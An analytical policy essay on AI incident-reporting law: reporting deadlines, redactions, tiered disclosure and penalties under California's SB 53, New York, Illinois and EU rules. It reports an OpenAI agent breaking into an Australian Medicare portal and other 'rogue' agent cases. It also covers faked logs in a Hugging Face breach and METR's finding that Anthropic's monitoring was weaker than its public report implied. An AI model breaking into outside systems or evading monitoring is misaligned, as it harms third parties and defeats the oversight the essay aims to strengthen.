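Immunity for prompt reports works only if the law defines "prompt". A deadline depends on which event starts the clock, how long the filer then has and what period the report must cover. With Form 13F, many managers used nearly all of the 45 days they had to file, and some traded just before the reporting date to make their reported holdings look better. AI developers have an extra opportunity to delay because often only the developer knows when it discovered an incident, whereas the end of a quarter is public knowledge.

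### What starts the clock

The reporting deadline could run from when an incident happens, when the developer discovers it, or when the developer concludes that it is serious enough to report. The date of the incident is the hardest for a developer to manipulate, but a developer can't report an incident it doesn't yet know about. The state laws and the EU Code of Practice therefore count from when the developer learns of the incident, though they differ on what counts as learning of it.

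| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Days to report | Days if there is imminent danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | discovers the incident | 15 | 1 |
| New York, RAISE Act | determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | 3 | 1 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 3 | 1 |
| EU Code of Practice | learns that its model was involved | 2 for critical infrastructure, 5 for a major cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline |

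The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. The California Legislature gave developers 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer could argue that it has not discovered one until its lawyers conclude that the event meets every part of the legal definition, which could take weeks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has two starting points for the reporting deadline, joined by "or". The natural reading is that the earlier one applies, but the act does not state this. The Illinois General Assembly used only the reasonable-belief test. Its approach is the best of the three because a court can apply the test by looking at what the engineers knew and when.

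All three states require the report to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an official who receives a report in September about a break-in in June can't tell from the form whether the report is late. A better form would also have fields for when the developer's systems first recorded the event, when an employee first noticed it and when the company decided to report it.

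The SEC gives companies more control over when the reporting period starts. A rule it adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must make this decision without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no maximum number of days.

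Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, judge that the SEC's cyber incident rule, combined with strong enforcement, seems to have worked, and that companies now disclose incidents much sooner. Some companies filed even before deciding whether an incident was material. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a breach seven days after detecting it and said it had not yet determined whether the financial effect would be material. After several such filings, a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different heading for incidents they had not yet determined to be material, so that investors would not assume they were.

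These filings can't show how many incidents companies judged immaterial and never disclosed. The evidence for AI is less encouraging. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they were almost exclusively about business matters such as partnerships and financial results. One reason may be that the form has no item for AI incidents. They propose adding one, but materiality to investors is the wrong test for public safety, since a break-in at a government agency may cost a large developer almost nothing.

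### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

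The table shows when different clocks would have required a notice, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Clock | Latest date for the notice |
|---|---|
| 15 days from the breach | 4 July |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August |
| Four business days from the company's finding that the breach is material | No fixed date |
| Actual notice | 10 September |

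These dates are hypothetical. The breach probably did not meet the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, and a report under those laws would have gone to a US state, not to Australia.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

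But 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and a deadline counted from discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay. A rule could also require developers to search their activity logs every month for listed events, such as unauthorized access to an outside system. If OpenAI had found the breach in a search within 30 days and reported it within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by about 22 July. Searches can miss events and depend on good records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to track relevant information continuously, because it is easily lost or overwritten before anyone notices an incident.

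The Medicare breach was one of many incidents that became public late. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. A June case first published on 16 October would have been at least 108 days old. OpenAI chose when to publish, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from finding the cases, investigating them or deciding what to say.

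The notice to Services Australia also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A reporting rule therefore needs a channel that someone monitors around the clock. Cal OES has a secure portal for reports to California, but the state AI laws don't require developers to notify the organization that their model attacked.

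It would be reasonable to require developers to notify both within the same period. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations by 30 September. It sent them when a model had bypassed an organization's security controls, might have made an online service less available or had otherwise harmed a website or service. A developer can apply these criteria without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

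Australia may now set a deadline. In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Accepting that recommendation doesn't commit the government to requiring reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

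### Reports at release and reports every quarter

A law can require a report when the developer releases a model, at regular intervals, or both. Unlike incident deadlines, these requirements help readers follow a model that is becoming more capable without anything going visibly wrong.

A report at release reaches customers when they need it, but it may come months after the developer's own staff began using the model. It also ties testing to the launch date. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument by METR and others that regular reporting saves time and avoids an incentive to rush assessments before a release. Suppose that Hazel, the invented developer, needs six weeks to test a new model for biological risks, and a rival announces that it will launch in three weeks. Hazel has a reason to cut the tests short if its only report is due at release. If it must also report every quarter, it can finish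 the tests and include the results in the next report.

That wouldn't make it safe to release a model before testing it, and a purely quarterly rule could leave the public using a model for months without any report on it. The rules should therefore still require a report at release, which should identify any unfinished tests and give a date for their results. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required developers to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days. The law Illinois later passed requires internal-use summaries about as often by default, but only the state receives them.

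If a quarterly report describes only the last day of the quarter, companies can tidy up just before it, as investment managers can with Form 13F. Suppose Hazel must report how many of its AI agents can change its training code without human approval. The number is 200 for ten weeks, rises to 5,000 for two weeks while Hazel rushes to finish a project, and falls to 150 in the last week. A last-day snapshot would show 150. An average over the 13 weeks would show about 935, which is more informative but still hides how far Hazel loosened its controls.

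The report should therefore give the highest value in the period, how long it lasted and the date of every significant change to safeguards or access. It should also cover models the developer started using and retired within the quarter, unlike Form 13F, which omits shares a manager bought and sold between reporting dates. Hazel could still loosen its controls but could no longer hide this by tightening them before the quarter ended. A brief software fault might make the highest value alarming, so the form should leave room for an explanation.

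Even a good quarterly report can arrive too late to be useful. Strauss and colleagues warn that fixed reporting dates encourage companies to plan around them and may delay crucial information. The SEC's cyber rule requires companies to report material incidents promptly and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. An AI rule could use the same combination with shorter intervals.

### A schedule the developer can choose

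California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments but lets developers choose "another reasonable schedule" without the state's approval. A developer may have good reasons to do so, such as matching its own safety reviews so that staff don't have to prepare the same material twice.

However, the statute doesn't define "reasonable" or set a maximum interval. Hazel could propose one summary a year, or one after each major model upgrade. If it found something worrying in March, it might write to the state on 30 March to move the next summary from 31 March to 30 June. A court could find that unreasonable, but only if someone challenged the schedule. SB 53 also doesn't specify what period each summary must cover, so a developer that changed its schedule could leave a period that no summary covers.

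New York's office could refuse such a change. Illinois's agency probably could too, although the law's wording might mean that its approval is needed only for the written updates. California could fix its clause by requiring approval for any interval longer than three months and letting a new schedule take effect only after the next report. Each summary should begin where the last one ended. The state could also publish the schedules, which would reveal nothing about the models, so that outsiders would know if a developer had arranged to report only once a year.

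### One model under three rules

The timing rule affects what readers know each month. Suppose Hazel finishes training a model in January, starts using it internally on 1 February and releases it on 15 June. In March, Hazel lets the model change training code without human approval. On 10 April, one of the model's agents breaks into an outside company's server, and Hazel discovers this on 20 April.

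The release-only rule requires one public report on the day of release. The quarterly rule requires a report to the government 30 days after each quarter ends, with a public summary on the same day. The combined rule requires both, plus notice to the government within 72 hours after internal use begins or Hazel discovers a serious incident.

| Month | Release-only | Quarterly | Event and quarterly |
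|---|---|---|---|
| January | Government and public know nothing | Government and public know nothing | Government and public know nothing |
| February | Nothing | Nothing | Government learns of internal use by 4 February; public knows nothing |
| March | Nothing | Nothing | No new reports |
| April | Nothing | Government learns of internal use and the March change on 30 April; public sees a summary | Government learns of the break-in by 23 April and the March change on 30 April; public sees the quarterly summary |
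| May | Nothing | No new reports | Government receives a full report on the break-in; public sees a summary once the server's owner has fixed the flaw |
| June | Government and public see the test results at release | Public can use the model, but there is no new report | Government and public see the test results at release |
| July | No new reports | Government learns of the break-in on 30 July; public sees a summary | Government and public receive the next quarterly update |

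Under the release-only rule, the government and the public don't learn that the model exists until 134 days after internal use begins, and they may never learn about the break-in. If Hazel decides not to release the model, they learn nothing. The quarterly rule shortens the 134-day delay to 88 days, but the government still doesn't hear about the break-in until 101 days after Hazel discovers it. Under the combined rule, the government hears about internal use within three days of its start and about the break-in within three days of its discovery.

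SB 53 includes all three kinds of report, but the outcome could still be close to the one in the release-only column. The break-in would probably fall outside the law's definition of an incident. The state would learn about internal use only if Hazel had assessed the risk and sent a summary on a quarterly schedule, and the public would not see that summary.

### An early notice and a later full report

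Short deadlines have drawbacks. The first account of an incident is often wrong or incomplete, as it was for the Hugging Face breach, where evidence of faked logs emerged more than a month after the attack. Writing a detailed report also takes time from the engineers who understand the problem and have to stop it. Early publication can help attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The emails about the Medicare breach show that Australian officials worried about OpenAI announcing it before the government was ready.

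Arnold and Llerena favor a simple notice followed by a fuller report, and they accept that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow more relaxed deadlines. But the arguments for delay apply mainly to the full report and to publication. A short private notice takes little staff time, and the developer can state in it that the facts are uncertain.

In the Medicare case, waiting for a complete account probably made containment harder. OpenAI could stop its own agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. The agency didn't hear about the flaw until 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

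Some EU laws already use staged reporting. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within another month, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, also allow an incomplete first report. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. A frontier AI rule should similarly let developers shut down a dangerous agent at once but require them to preserve its logs and the exact version of the model.

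For frontier AI, the first notice could be due 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that a listed event occurred. It would give the key dates, the systems affected, whether the danger continues and whom the developer has told. The full report could follow 30 days later and explain the cause, the response and what remains unknown. If the investigation is unfinished by then, the developer should file what it knows and send monthly updates.

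The full report should be due on a fixed date. If it were due only after the developer had "resolved" the incident, the developer could postpone it by keeping the investigation open. The EU Code of Practice allows 60 days after resolution for the final report, but it limits this problem by requiring updates at least every four weeks until then.

Developers might also minimize an incident in the first notice and correct the record after public attention has moved on, much as some investment managers may have used restatements of Form 13F. All three state laws say that a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, so it can leave an outdated account in place. A better rule would make corrections mandatory and require the developer to explain each important change from the first notice. Officials could then see whether the developer had learned something new or left out something it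 already knew.

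## What may be kept secret, from whom and for how long?

Even a complete report, filed on time, may be unsafe to publish in full. Developers have four legitimate reasons to keep parts of a report from the public, and Hazel, the invented developer, could have all four in one quarter.

- Some passages would help an attacker. If Hazel tests whether its model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the transcript of a successful test is itself a guide.
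- Some contain trade secrets. To explain why its new model is better at hacking, Hazel may have to describe a training method that rivals would copy.
- Some describe security. If Hazel lists the commands that set off its monitoring system, a thief will avoid them.
- Some concern an unfinished investigation. If one of Hazel's agents has broken into another company's server, describing the flaw before the owner has fixed it invites more break-ins.

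Hazel can usually publish the finding and withhold the detail, for example by giving the score on the virus test but not the transcript. Occasionally the finding is sensitive too, for instance if an easy trick defeats a safeguard that every major developer uses. A rule has to allow such findings to be withheld, although a developer could also claim that a merely embarrassing result is sensitive.

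### What the laws let developers redact

SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It does not allow redactions just to avoid embarrassment, but the developer decides what is necessary, and no official has to review the decision. To seek a penalty, the Attorney General would have to suspect that a redaction was improper without having seen the redacted text.

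The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Hazel could write that it had withheld two test results because the tasks would help someone attack a power grid, or it could write "redacted for security reasons". The California Legislature set no standard for how specific the description must be, so either might comply.

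A redaction under SB 53 has no end date. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but it never has to publish the text or hand it to the state. By contrast, an investment manager with confidential treatment usually had to disclose a position within a year.

SB 53 gives developers a right to redact only the documents they publish, such as safety frameworks and transparency reports. It gives no similar right for the incident reports and internal-use summaries they send to Cal OES. But a summary can leave out a detail without showing that anything is missing, so Hazel may not need a right to redact.

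California exempts those documents entirely from its public-records law, along with reports from employees who warn of dangers. The legislature's stated reason was that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That justifies withholding some passages, but the exemption covers every page, including harmless facts such as the month a developer began using a model. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments of internal models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that requirement among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

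New York and Illinois have nearly the same redaction rules, and neither requires developers to send the state the passages they redact from published documents. Of the four sets of rules, only the EU's Code of Practice lets a regulator see the full text without asking, because developers that sign it send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's unredacted report

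A reader of a redacted report can't tell how much the missing passages matter. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and gave METR the internal version. METR has read both, which gives other readers a rare chance to learn how they compare.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

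The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use, including a section on important limitations. A careful reader of the whole appendix could still have overestimated the monitoring. A general description explains how a system is supposed to work, but examples of what it caught and missed show how well it works in practice. Those examples are also the most specific part of a report, so a company that redacts for honest security reasons will tend to remove them first, which can make its monitoring look better than it is even if nobody intended that.

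The size of the effect is unknown, since the examples are still private. Jurkovic and colleagues also call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders learn about the difference. It could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A developer that shows its internal report to no outsiders avoids this kind of criticism, which is a good reason to make outside access compulsory.

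Anthropic's public report also said that AI was "not yet" speeding up the company's own research by a factor of two. The private version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

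The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, and it is hard to see what trade secret those details would have revealed. A rule should require the public version of a conclusion to express the same confidence as the full version.

By October, METR had much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like" and says the company can't publish everything because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk from the resulting study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information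 could speed up other AI developers.

That reason may well be sound, but readers of the study still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. They do have an unusually clear account of what is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The study includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

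### Rules for withholding, tested against Form 13F

Investment managers' use of confidential treatment suggests several rules for frontier AI. Each needs adjusting, because disclosing a test transcript can do more damage than disclosing a list of shares.

A frontier AI rule should require the developer to send the regulator the complete report by the day it publishes the redacted one. In 1997, Berkshire Hathaway left Wells Fargo off its public form but told the SEC about the stake. Under SB 53, however, the state sees the same redacted transparency report as everyone else.

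The main objection to giving the regulator copies of secret documents is that spies and thieves could steal them from there too. If ten offices each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The developer could therefore keep the most dangerous material, such as virus protocols, on its own premises and let officials read it there. The regulator would hold a list of these items and a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

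**Developers should justify each item they withhold.** The SEC refused D. E. Shaw's request to hide its whole portfolio but quickly approved later requests for 23 stocks at a time. A similar rule for AI would require Hazel to give a reason for each withheld result or passage, rather than one reason for a whole chapter.

This works less well for safety findings than for shares, because findings depend on one another. Hazel might have a good reason for withholding each of five failed tests, yet the remaining report would show only successes. The regulator should therefore also ask whether someone who read only the public version would reach the same conclusion about risk as someone who read everything. If not, Hazel should have to add a sentence correcting the impression. For Anthropic's monitoring, the correction might have been that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker.

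**A visible marker should show where something is missing.** Investors took the absence of Wells Fargo from Berkshire's form for a sale. A marker stops readers from making that mistake, and it gives them some evidence of its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that developers withhold examples of monitoring failures for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A reader who sees the marker should raise the estimate to

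(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

When readers take a marked redaction as a sign of danger, they penalize safe developers that have real secrets. But if a regulator rejects every redaction that lacks a genuine reason, and genuine reasons are equally common for safe and dangerous models, a redaction no longer suggests that a model is dangerous. Honest developers therefore benefit from having someone check their redactions.

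A marker can itself reveal sensitive information, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without doing so. In those cases the marker could name only the chapter and the legal ground, and an outside reader could state whether the missing text matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated, for example, that except where noted, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

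**A pending request should not keep information secret for long.** Managers could omit a position until the SEC refused their request, which often took months. SB 53 avoids the wait by letting developers redact without asking, but then nobody decides whether the redactions are justified. A better procedure would let Hazel publish its redacted report on time and give the regulator ten working days to accept or reject each redaction.

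The workload would be manageable. If a dozen developers each filed four reports a year with ten withheld items in each, the regulator would have 480 decisions to make. At two hours each, they would take one person about 24 weeks.

Officials may still miss the deadline, so the rule should specify what happens to a secrecy claim if they do. Trade-secret claims could lapse, with the information published automatically after a warning. The harm would be mostly financial, and developers would no longer benefit from the regulator's delay. Security claims could stay in force while a senior official takes over the decision, because automatically publishing something like a virus protocol would be reckless when it can't be undone.

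**Secrecy should expire unless the developer renews it.** Form 13F's fixed confidentiality periods suit trading, but AI developers may want to hide a bad result indefinitely, so they would probably renew whenever they could. Each renewal should require a new reason, and the original reason should count for less over time, because a training method that was valuable in January may be common knowledge by December. The model may be out of use when a redaction expires, but readers could still learn whether the developer's earlier summary was fair.

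**The regulator should publish the number of requests and refusals for each developer.** Request counts alone would be misleading because the SEC refused few of the requests from Chesapeake Partners, the heaviest user of confidential treatment. With only a dozen AI developers, the numbers will be small, and two refusals out of three requests prove little. The regulator should therefore also publish the grounds for each refusal. Hazel could lower its count by merging several redactions into one, so the regulator should define what counts as one item.

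### Different readers for different details

These rules distinguish only between the public and the regulator, but other readers could also use some of the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different parts of a report.

In their framework, only government receives details of how developers train and deploy models, including current and planned training runs. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards goes to government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Other developers receive it only if they contribute reports of their own. This reciprocity gives companies a reason to take part in a voluntary scheme. Under a mandatory rule, it would matter mostly for developers the rule doesn't cover,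 such as foreign companies.

The two kinds of information are hard to separate, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A training technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it. Developers could exploit this by labelling an awkward safety finding as training information, so the regulator should make the final decision on the category.

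Charnock and colleagues propose a scheme for internal models that also gives the public a summary. It would let developers publish some facts after a short delay. For example, a developer could tell auditors immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell everyone else later. If exact computing figures would reveal its strategy, the developer could publish relative figures, such as the growth since the last report.

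The table shows how such a scheme might treat four items in Hazel's report.

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | Other developers | Government | Secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of help with a dangerous virus | Score and conclusion | Test method | Which safeguards failed | Everything, with transcripts read on site | No fixed date for the instructions; review every two years |
| New training method | That the method changed | Its effect on safety results | Nothing | Full description | After one year, unless renewed |
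| Gap in monitoring | That a test found a serious gap | Examples of what the system missed | Enough to check their own systems | Everything | When Hazel fixes the gap, or after 90 days unless renewed |
| Break-in under investigation | That an incident happened | Activity logs, once the danger is over | The technique the agent used | Everything | When the server's owner fixes the flaw, or after 90 days unless renewed |

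If Hazel picks the vetted researchers, it can choose people who are likely to be sympathetic or who depend on its goodwill for future access. The regulator should therefore keep the list and admit more than one team.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a developer's report against an accepted standard. Cotra argues that nobody can develop such standards while relying on opaque judgments. On this view, showing evidence to a few vetted readers is a poor substitute for publishing it, because other scientists can neither test those readers' reasoning nor build on it.

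METR's October assessment supports the objection. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. More readers would help most with evidence like that. Tiered disclosure is still better than letting a developer show the evidence to nobody, but the evidence should still be published later wherever possible. The regulator could also require developers to publish a harmless version of a withheld example, with the names of systems and the exact commands changed.

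### When the government keeps the information to itself

A regulator can receive everything and still do little with it, as the SEC did with Form 13F for decades. Secrecy makes this more likely because outsiders can't see the reports, so they can't use them or complain that officials have ignored them.

SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The clause does not mention summaries about internal use, and the act separately requires Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. If a summary revealed that Hazel's unreleased model had learned to evade monitoring, an official would have no clear authority to warn the federal government, although the act doesn't expressly forbid it.

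Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since reports on internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, where the federal government will usually take the lead. They warn that the information is much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Most of the work is done once a developer has written the report, so they want governments to share it wherever it can be kept confidential.

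The clause also leaves out foreign governments and companies whose systems are at risk. If California had received an early report of the Medicare breach, nothing in SB 53 would have expressly allowed it to warn Australia. The EU AI Act is more flexible, since Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore one day learn about an American model from the EU.

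The Californian public will learn even less. The annual digest from Cal OES covers only critical safety incidents, and the definition is so narrow that there may be few to report. The digest need not mention the internal-use summaries.

Wider sharing increases the risk of leaks. Kolt and colleagues would send sensitive reports only to government bodies that can protect them, understand them, act on them and do so impartially. Few state agencies meet all four conditions yet. A law could name the federal and state offices that qualify and require Cal OES to send them any report of a serious danger within a few days. It could also require Cal OES to publish how many summaries it received, how many led to questions and how many it passed on. The public could then see if the office was filing reports away unread, without learning anything about any model.

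Governments can also keep their own work secret. In early November, according to The Information, the Trump administration was refusing to disclose information about its voluntary framework for examining leading models before release. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, but not which models the government tests, how long it has to test them or what happens after a bad result. Until those facts are public, a developer can advertise that the government examined its model, and customers won't know whether the examination was demanding.

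## How can false, late or missing reports be detected and deterred?

A developer can ignore rules on content, timing and secrecy if nobody notices, or if the fine is small enough to treat as a cost of business. A developer that cares only about money will report honestly when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting.

Suppose Hazel, the invented developer, finds a serious flaw in a model and preserves $50 million in sales by reporting it a month late. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is only $200,000. Even if detection is certain, Hazel ends up $49 million ahead, so better detection alone can't deter the delay.

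California's Attorney General might argue that a report with 60 false results contains 60 violations, which would raise the maximum fine to $60 million. But SB 53 doesn't define a violation, and one late report is hard to count as more than one. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also makes each fine depend on the violation's severity, so a developer may pay less than the maximum.

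Developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which the formula leaves out. In the Hugging Face case, California is using other laws to try to make OpenAI give up profits, a remedy that grows with the company's gain. However, these pressures work only if someone discovers the problem, and many of the reports never become public.

### What larger penalties would change

Lawmakers have considered much higher fines. Late amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Fines in New York and Illinois rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever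 is higher.

The table applies each maximum to a single report that Hazel files 30 days late, assuming yearly revenue of $10 billion.

| Rule | Maximum fine for Hazel | Chance of detection needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
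| Schatz–Warner bill | $7.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 17% |

Daily fines work best when the developer gains little from further delay. Hazel's $50 million gain from a 30-day delay comes to about $1.7 million a day. If the gain kept growing at that rate, a fine of $250,000 a day would always total less than the gain. If the gain stopped after the first month, the fines would match it on day 200. With a 20% chance of detection, the daily fine would have to exceed $8.3 million to deter a 30-day delay. Fines should accrue from the day the report was due, or a developer could reduce its total by hiding the failure for longer.

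A fine based on revenue grows with the company, but the gain from reporting late may grow too. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of sales, so it would be too small to deter a delay that saved Hazel a month of sales. The EU's cap never falls below €15 million, which matters for a lab that sells nothing, because 3% of its revenue would be zero. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California's vetoed SB 1047 instead capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million.

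Another penalty would be to take away the developer's right to choose its own reporting schedule. Suppose keeping that right would let Hazel repeat the delay once a year for three more years, gaining $50 million each time. Losing it would then cost Hazel $150 million. Together with SB 53's $1 million fine, that loss would deter the first delay if the chance of detection were above about 33% (0.33 × $151 million ≈ $50 million). An honest developer that lost this right would lose only some convenience. The penalty would not deter a developer that needed to hide only one finding.

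The most severe European penalty is exclusion from the market. In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If Hazel earned $2 billion a year in the EU, a month's suspension would cost it about $167 million in sales. But a suspension would also hurt customers, and Hazel might reasonably doubt that officials would withdraw a widely used model over a late report.

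Regulators therefore need penalties between a small fine and a ban. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. For high-risk AI developers, it suggests corrective action plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of violations. A regulator could first set a deadline for fixing the report, then move to the next penalty if the developer missed it.

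### Ways to catch a false report

No single method has to catch most false reports. The table uses invented detection chances to show how several weak methods can work together.

| Method | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss | Assumed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and targeted audits | Tests left out of a report, altered results | Work that left no records | 20% |
| Signed attestations | Gaps that an executive finds before signing | Facts that staff hide from the executive | 5% |
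| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, pressure to change a finding | Secrets known only to a few loyal staff | 15% |
| Reports by victims | Break-ins and other harm to outsiders | Anything that stays inside the company | 10% |
| Cloud providers' records | Undeclared training runs, false compute totals | Test results, and work on the developer's own chips | 10% |
| Comparison of successive reports | Missing tests, changed thresholds, contradictions | A false account that stays consistent | 10% |

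If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one catches the false report is

1 − (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

With audits alone, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter a $50 million gain. With all six methods, about $95 million would be enough. The real benefit of combining methods would probably be smaller, because one decision can defeat several of them at once. If Hazel keeps poor records, for example, auditors and executives will both find less.

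Random audits prevent developers from learning which reports are safe to falsify. If a regulator randomly audits one report in five, a developer that falsifies a single quarterly report has a 20% chance of having it audited, and one that falsifies all four in a year has a 59% chance of having at least one audited. The regulator can then use targeted audits to follow up warning signs, such as a complaint or a sudden fall in the number of tests.

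The auditor should draw its sample from the developer's computing logs, because an omitted test won't appear in the report. If the logs show 100 tests and the report omits five that failed, an auditor that checks 20 of the logged tests at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five.

Requiring a named executive to sign the report doesn't uncover problems by itself, but it gives the executive a personal reason to look for them. SB 53 fines the company, and an executive may worry more about ruining their own career than about the company paying $1 million. The executive should attest that the report includes every required test and incident, and list the checks made to confirm this. Otherwise, executives could protect themselves by not looking for problems.

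Victims can report what a developer missed or concealed, as Hugging Face showed. However, SB 53 requires state officials to review incident reports from developers but only permits them to review reports from the public. A better rule would require officials to review both and to ask developers to search their logs for a match, since victims often can't tell whose model attacked them.

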